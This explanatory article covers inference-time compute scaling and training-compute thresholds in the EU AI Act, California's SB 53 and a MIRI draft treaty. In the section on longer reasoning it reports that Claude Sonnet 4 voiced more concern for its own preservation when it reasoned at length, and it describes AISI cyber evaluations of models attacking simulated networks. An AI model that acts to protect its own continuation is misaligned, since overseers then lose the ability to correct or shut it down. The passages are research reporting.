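# Inference-time compute scaling and limits on AI training compute

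## Training caps and the computation they leave out

Inference-time compute scaling means getting better results from a finished AI model by using more computation each time someone runs it. The main laws on the most powerful models are instead based on the computation used to train them. Some rules set a *training threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a developer must test the model, report on it or secure it. A *training cap* forbids training with more than a set amount of computation. Both treat the amount of training computation as a proxy for what the model will be able to do. Inference-time scaling casts doubt on that proxy because it can improve a model's performance without any more training.

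### FLOP, tokens and the stages of a model's life

These rules measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure a total, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s running at that speed for a week perform about 10²² FLOP. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴, which is two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

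A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its output depends on its *parameters*, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Much of the post-training that follows is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The parameters normally stay fixed during *deployment*, when the model responds to users' requests. *Inference compute* is the computation used to produce those responses.

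Pretraining used to take far more computation than anything else a developer did, but that has been changing. According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4 in 2025. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about half of that computation.

### What training costs and what an answer costs

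In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives developers a rule of thumb for the cost of training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. In training, a backward pass then works out how each parameter ought to change, and that takes about four more. A model in use needs only the forward pass, so the cost of running it is:

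inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

*Active* parameters are the ones used to produce a given token. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of theirs, so the parameter count in both formulas is the active one. Both formulas are approximations, and they omit some computation that grows with the length of the text the model is processing.

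One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer (roughly 750 words) with the finished model takes 2 × 3.8 billion × 1,000, or 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP. The training run therefore took about as much computation as ten billion such answers. A single H100 at its peak speed would need 2.4 years for the training and less than a hundredth of a second for the answer.

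For a dense model, the ratio of training compute to the compute for one answer is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in the answer. The ratio doesn't depend on the model's size because the number of parameters cancels out. If a user had the small model write a million tokens instead of a thousand before giving its answer, this would still take only one ten-millionth of the compute used in training. A user could therefore use much more compute on a single question before the amount became large relative to training.

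Summed over all users, however, inference can use more compute than training. At a hundred million answers a day, the model in the example would match its training compute in about a hundred days. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that total inference for widely used systems can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. But that total is spread over millions of unrelated requests, and only the amount used on a single task matters for the model's capability.

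### The lines that exist and the lines proposed

The table compares the main legal thresholds with the best-known proposal for a cap, a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

| Rule | Training FLOP | What applies above the line | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
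| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties: publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents; further duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Duty: report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
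| MIRI draft, monitored runs | 10²² | Duties: report the run beforehand, obtain approval, accept monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, post-training | 10²³ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, any training run | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Proposal |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated on 27 July, keeps the 10²⁵ figure. The duties have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market were given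 two years to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The act counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as well as the original training run, toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA policy archive). It does not limit the size of model a developer may train. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In June 2026, two members of Congress circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year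 preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November, though, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to put SB 53 into practice (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first real compute threshold anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and the federal government now has no such threshold.

### Why regulators count training compute

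MIRI would rather limit capabilities than training compute, and nobody involved thinks FLOP are dangerous in themselves. But a developer can find out what a model can do only once it exists. The developer can calculate the training compute before buying any chip time, using the planned number of parameters and amount of text.

Training compute can also be measured without knowing the model's design. The formula in the Commission's annex multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the annex's examples took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which at half of peak speed is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Chips leave traces such as purchase records and power bills, so an outsider may be able to check the figure. California's SB 53 orders a review of its definitions by 1 January 2027, and the reviewers must consider whether developers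 can tell beforehand that the law will cover them and whether anyone else can verify it.

Measuring training compute is less exact than the formulas suggest. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% and counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. MIRI's draft uses the raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard for measuring training compute exists. A 30% error makes little difference, though, when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

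The strongest reason to regulate training compute is that it has tracked capability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular curves along which a model's error in predicting unseen text (its *pretraining loss*) falls as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute and then kept rising. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The dispute makes little difference to a regulator, since only the larger models could do the arithmetic either way. A recital of the AI Act claims only that training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

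A high threshold also exempts almost everyone. Training runs above it cost millions of dollars, so universities and small companies are exempt without having to prove anything.

Better algorithms weaken the approximation over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. A fixed limit therefore lets through more capable models each year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made this point about SB 53 soon after it passed, noting that DeepSeek's latest models fell under 10²⁶ although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The law journal article concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. That seems right for a threshold, which has much more room for error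 than a cap. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer does some paperwork or contests the classification, and if it misses a dangerous one, the Commission, at least, can designate it individually.

### The case for a hard cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, before somebody builds superintelligence. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until alignment is solved, which could take decades.

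Testing and reporting requirements would not be enough for this purpose, because a model has to exist before it can be tested, and a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. The halt also has to begin well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that AI able to automate AI research could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, and they want to stop before that point. Someone less worried about this feedback loop could defend a higher cap that held AI at about human level and kept more of the benefits. MIRI hopes that the truly unacceptable level lies above the best models of 2025, but it does not know how far above, so it would rather keep AI below the level of those models.

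On where to set the cap, MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws are little help because they predict loss, which is hard to translate into real abilities, and assume fixed algorithms and data. Meanwhile, AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices real help with biological weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

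MIRI set the 10²⁴ FLOP limit a little below the training compute of models that already existed and had not proved catastrophic. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI left the gap partly to allow for algorithmic progress during the one or two years it expected to pass before the agreement took effect.

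The 10²⁴ FLOP cap leaves little margin. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that the recent trend looks faster. At the threefold rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP run in late 2026 is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 2025 efficiency, which is the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. About six months later, a run of the same size would be equivalent to more than the training compute of gpt-oss-120B. The cap therefore makes sense only alongside the draft's other main provision, a ban on research into better algorithms, and the power it gives an international technical body to change the thresholds.

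The lower thresholds address practical problems. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were free to download. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them, so post-training is limited to 10²³ FLOP. The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is about a week's work for sixteen H100s, the most computing power anyone would be allowed to keep outside declared facilities. Hobbyists would not cross it by accident. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve any run above this threshold in writing before it started, so the "duty" is closer to a licence.

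Violations of a higher threshold would be easier to detect, since 100,000 chips on a 10²⁶ FLOP run are much more conspicuous than 1,000 chips on a 10²⁴ FLOP run, but MIRI gave this little weight. One reader of its post replied that superintelligence might take as little as 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. No inspectorate could then enforce the threshold, the reader argued, so the plan shouldn't depend on one. MIRI calls its threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins.

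The European and Californian thresholds are based on training compute, which is fixed when training ends, and none of these rules limits the compute a model later uses to answer questions. Ord warned in October 2025 that the link between training compute and performance, on which such rules rely, may be breaking down as developers use more compute at inference. Treating a training FLOP threshold as a capability threshold assumes that a trained model is equally capable whether it uses a second or a year of chip time on a question.

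## How longer reasoning makes one model more capable

The simplest way to spend more computation on a question is to let the model write more before it answers.

### Why writing more helps

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. To choose a token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is. If the model has to answer immediately, any calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must fit into a single pass.

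Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. To multiply 47 × 86, a model can write 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add the two to get 4,042, so it does only one easy step at a time. The earlier results stay in the text, where the model can read them when it needs them. This text is called a *chain of thought*. A longer chain gives the model more computation in sequence and more room to store what it has worked out.

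By the formula in the previous section, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a 50,000-token chain takes about 10¹⁶. An H100 at its peak speed could do the arithmetic for the answer in a tenth of a second and for the chain in ten seconds. The real wait is longer, because the model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that Anthropic's best public model generates 103 tokens per second. At that speed, 50,000 tokens take about eight minutes.

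### Learning to use a long chain

A long chain of reasoning doesn't help if the model repeats itself or builds on an early mistake. Developers train models to use long chains well through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics or programming tasks that come with tests. An *answer checker*, here usually a simple program, grades the model's attempts, so nobody has to write out correct solutions. If the model succeeds more often when it rechecks its arithmetic, training makes it recheck more often. A model trained this way is called a *reasoning model*.

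OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to break tricky steps into simpler ones, to recognise and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as implicit search, meaning that the model tries and abandons options within one continuous piece of text, without a separate search program to direct it.

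*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that training affects whether longer reasoning helps models answer questions about audio. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. Standard reinforcement learning made the results erratic, and longer reasoning still didn't help. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning along the way, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the best length can evidently be very short for some tasks.

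Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet: 3.6, which had no reasoning training, and 3.7, which did and which Anthropic probably built from 3.6. With chains of reasoning of equal length, 3.7 was only slightly better at mathematics. But it could make productive use of chains about 30 times as long, and most of its advantage came from the extra length.

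### The o1 curves and how to read them

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts that became the standard illustration of inference scaling. Both showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One chart plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute, and in both, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this reinforcement learning, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

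The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied compute by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off, but Ord found from a later version with relative values that both axes covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, o1's score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference, and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning.

The two charts are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis most likely shows reinforcement-learning compute alone, because o1 would be unlikely to score 25% at the low end if OpenAI had also used little compute for pretraining. The absolute amounts of compute must also differ greatly because, as a commenter on *o1 a technical primer* noted, a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training once, but not on every question.

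A straight line on a logarithmic axis has a simple equation:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

Here *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, about 30 percentage points on o1's inference chart. If o1 scored 20% with 1,000 tokens per problem, it would need 10,000 tokens to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 80%. The first 30 points would take 9,000 extra tokens, and the next 30 would take 90,000. On a linear axis, the same data would form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The line can't stay straight indefinitely, because another tenfold increase would put accuracy at 110%, so the straight part is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

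Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that needing exponentially more compute is typical of brute force, meaning the same basic attempt repeated many times. Brown and colleagues had tested this by running models up to thousands of times per problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a log-x chart, their results also formed nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. This pattern would appear if, for example, a third of the problems in a test took about ten attempts to solve by luck, a third took a hundred and a third took a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts would then solve another third of the test, even though the method had not improved.

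The o1 chart could not show whether o1's reasoning was better than brute-force repetition. Forethought, a research organisation, guessed that it was, since OpenAI would otherwise have had little reason to spend so long developing o1. Better evidence would be a steeper line than repetition produces, or a higher *plateau*, the point beyond which more inference compute no longer improves results. A line that only shifts to the left means the same scores take less compute by a constant factor.

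Comparing models also requires testing them with the same compute budgets. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored far above o1 on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, but its high setting used over 1,000 times as much compute as o1's low setting. The high setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would have solved one for about $3. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the improvement came from the better model rather than the extra compute.

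### Scores at different effort settings

Developers now let customers choose how long a model reasons, usually through an effort setting. This allows comparisons of the same model at different levels of inference compute. The table covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. The token counts come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. They cover the company's whole Intelligence Index, a set of tests on which it also scored the model at each setting. The last two columns come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and measures how efficiently it learns to win them.

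| Effort setting | Output tokens for the index | Index score | ARC-AGI-3, own notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 54.3 million | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

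The model's score on the index rose more slowly as it used more tokens. Raising effort from low to medium added nine points with fewer than twice as many tokens, while going from medium to max added five points and took three times as many tokens.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a flatter curve. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, while its output tokens rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million. Going from extra high to max raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76 and the score by one point. (Artificial Analysis revises its index, so these scores can be compared within a model but not with those in the table.) At max, Fable 5.2, released in November, uses 275 million tokens, and each task takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026)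 judges it worthwhile only at high effort and less efficient at the lower settings.

In the ARC-AGI-3 runs labelled "own notes only", the software around the model kept only the model's written notes from one move to the next. More reasoning effort raised the score a great deal in these runs, although low effort did worse than none. The total cost fell as the score rose, from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at max, presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves. In the runs in the last column, the software also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed it when the conversation grew long. GPT-6 Astra then scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. On the games solved under both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens than with notes alone.

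Keeping the chain of thought between moves therefore mattered more here than the amount of reasoning. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to redo much of it. This complicates inferring capability from compute, because a change in the surrounding software improved performance more than all the effort settings together, and it also reduced computation.

### Larger budgets and longer tasks

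An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and reading the results. Its chain can run to millions of tokens, so one score at one budget no longer describes it well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats the score as a curve over spending. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) then measured how its models' success rate on the problem varied with inference compute.

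The broadest measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with compute budgets well above the usual ones. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older text with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs on the main benchmarks it was told whether each answer was right.

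The next table gives the average gain across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Its last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
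| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose very little, but the token budget grew by only a third, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by contrast, the models had little left to gain. None of the slopes comes near o1's 30 points per tenfold increase, partly because these measurements start at the budgets where evaluators normally stop.

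The averages need care because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied among models by almost as much as its average. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if *any* of its answers was right, which overstates the performance of a model that can't tell which answer to keep. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and by 8.3 points when it did not.

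Newer models gained more from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The newer models' main advantage was that they could solve harder problems and did so more consistently, though they did not always need fewer tokens. They therefore have a higher plateau, which could not be established from the o1 chart.

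Cybersecurity provides the longest tasks. A common measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a given probability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lifts the best models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models benefit more from the extra tokens.

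AISI's hardest exercises are simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two such exercises. Letting them use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and the operator needed no special skill to get this gain. But a better model helped far more. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps of The Last Ones on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A later model was the first to finish all 32 steps, and no model has done so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

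How much of this counts as inference scaling is debatable. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that bigger tasks take more work. A person also needs more hours to write a large program than a small one, but we don't conclude that the extra hours made the person more capable. AISI's data fit this view. Across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. On this view, more inference adds capability only beyond the range where this proportion holds, when a model needs disproportionately more tokens for each further gain.

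The distinction matters for costs, because within the proportional range an agent stays equally cheap relative to a human however long the job. It matters less for a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, because a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens misses the 14-hour tasks either way. METR judges that on most tasks today, agents do better than humans when both have small budgets and worse when both have large ones, because the agents' curve flattens sooner.

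### When longer reasoning does harm

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out how. In the simplest task, they told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added one to five irrelevant snippets of mathematics or code, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two. The task had 2,500 questions with mathematical distractions and 2,500 with code.

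Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they asked for more or less thinking, with a token budget for most of the models. In the "natural" version, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. In both versions, Claude Opus 4 got almost everything right with mathematical distractions when it reasoned briefly, but only 85–90% right when it reasoned at length. With code distractions, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version with five mathematical distractions.

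The DeepSeek result is the most dramatic, but it may not show that longer reasoning causes errors. R1 did not get worse when the researchers asked it to reason for longer, so its longest answers may have been long because it was already confused. The same doubt applies to a set of logic puzzles, where most models did worse when their answers ran long without prompting, but Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini did better when asked to think more. Opus 4's failures on the counting questions are stronger evidence that longer reasoning can itself cause errors. In their chains of thought, models would consider the simple answer, then return to the distractions and try to use every piece of information in the prompt, which suggests how these errors arise.

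In another task, models predicted grades from a list of facts, and longer reasoning shifted some of them from sensible assumptions towards plausible but irrelevant factors. A few worked examples largely corrected this. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned longer. On ordinary arithmetic tests, however, accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length. Gema and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so their results don't establish how common these are in normal use.

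Newer models can still score lower when they reason longer, though the drops are smaller than in older models. All Things How, a technology site, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on Humanity's Last Exam at low effort, 55.4% at extra high and 54.7% at max. The drop from extra high to max is small enough to be noise. The cause is clearer for Claude Opus 5, which lost points at max effort on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that penalises unnecessary changes. In one case described in The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, the model fixed a fault at low effort by changing a single character, but at extra high effort it rewrote all the surrounding code.

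Declines like these barely limit what a capped model could do, because its user can pick whichever setting works best, but plateaus are a firmer limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, and they often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. AISI suspects that feedback is the crucial factor, because an agent can run its code or test an attack but has no comparable way to check medical advice. Ord likewise expects the largest gains on tasks with verifiable solutions and on those that take humans a long time.

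A weak model's performance can level off even on tasks with good feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones within 100 million tokens, apparently because it could not do the remaining steps. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds plateaus among models from every release period it examines. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, and on harder and longer tasks they also gained more from each extra token.

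## Sampling many answers and searching among them

Another way to use more computation on a question is to ask it many times. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. With *repeated sampling*, a user collects many independent answers and submits one. This works only if at least one answer is right and the user or a program can identify it.

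### How often at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 99.996%.

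The compute required rises in proportion to the number of attempts, *k*, but the attempts are independent, so they can run at the same time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared parallel attempts with longer reasoning on competition mathematics, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but a vote among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

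*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, is the source of the brute-force results that Forethought compared with o1's. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. On all four, *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose smoothly as the number of attempts grew. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result anyone had reached was 43%.

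Some of the smallest models gained the most. Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. Part of that gain may be luck, since only the final answer counted and many of the answers are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 of a larger model's chains of thought that had led to right answers on easier problems, and found over 90% of them sound. More attempts didn't help where *p* was practically zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single task from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts at each.

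The formula applies to one problem at a time, and the average over a benchmark rises more slowly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the model's success rate on each problem instead and calculated 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and many of the extra attempts went to problems it had already solved.

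*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the shape of the slower curve. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, every 69 further attempts halve the chance that all attempts fail. The Pythia data showed this exponential decline on individual problems. Averaged over all the problems, however, the unsolved share fell only as a power of the number of attempts *k*, roughly as *k*⁻ᶜ for some constant *c*. If *c* were 0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share would take ten times as many attempts. This happens when enough problems have success rates close to zero, because the easy problems are solved early and further progress depends on the hardest ones.

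A tester can use the same mathematics to forecast results at large budgets from how single-attempt success rates vary across problems. On synthetic data, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extrapolating the average. It depends on an assumption about how success rates are distributed among the hardest problems, because a small sample can't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of success from zero.

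### Choosing one attempt

Coverage is only an upper limit on how often the user gets a right answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried three ways to pick an answer without knowing the solution: the most common answer (a *majority vote*), the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement from any method between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

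The accuracy of a majority vote levels off because the vote converges on whatever answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, a large enough vote is almost always right. If the percentages are swapped, the vote is almost always wrong, and adding samples makes an error more likely. Voting is still useful before it levels off. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, the best scores in OpenAI's original o1 announcement came from majority votes over 64 samples.

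A checker that examines each attempt separately can pick out a right answer that occurs only once. Its value depends on how often it passes wrong ones. Suppose it passes every right answer and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. Out of *N* samples, about *pN* are right, and all of these pass. About (1 − *p*)*N* are wrong, and *b*(1 − *p*)*N* of these pass too. The share of passed answers that are right is:

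*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

*N* cancels out, so drawing more samples doesn't change this share. If *p* and *b* are both 1%, then 10,000 samples contain about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that pass. A user who picks one of these 199 answers at random is right about half the time.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Checker passes 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
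| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

The checker's error rate has to be well below the model's success rate, so harder problems need better checkers. A checker that is good enough for a strong model may be useless for a weak one, which solves fewer problems.

This ceiling is easy to miss in a small test. Iyengar gives a formula that also covers the chance that no attempt passes. With *s* standing for the chance that an attempt passes, which is *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*, the chance of submitting a right answer is:

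(*p* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

When *p* and *b* are both 1%, ten samples give a success rate of 9.2%, compared with 9.6% with a perfect checker. With 100 samples the rates are 44% and 63%, and with 1,000 they are 50% and almost 100%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how far repeated sampling can improve accuracy on short programming tasks. They sampled at least 200 solutions per task on one benchmark, kept those that passed its ordinary tests, and ran a much more thorough set of tests on them. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. The weakest models did so often enough that they could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of samples.

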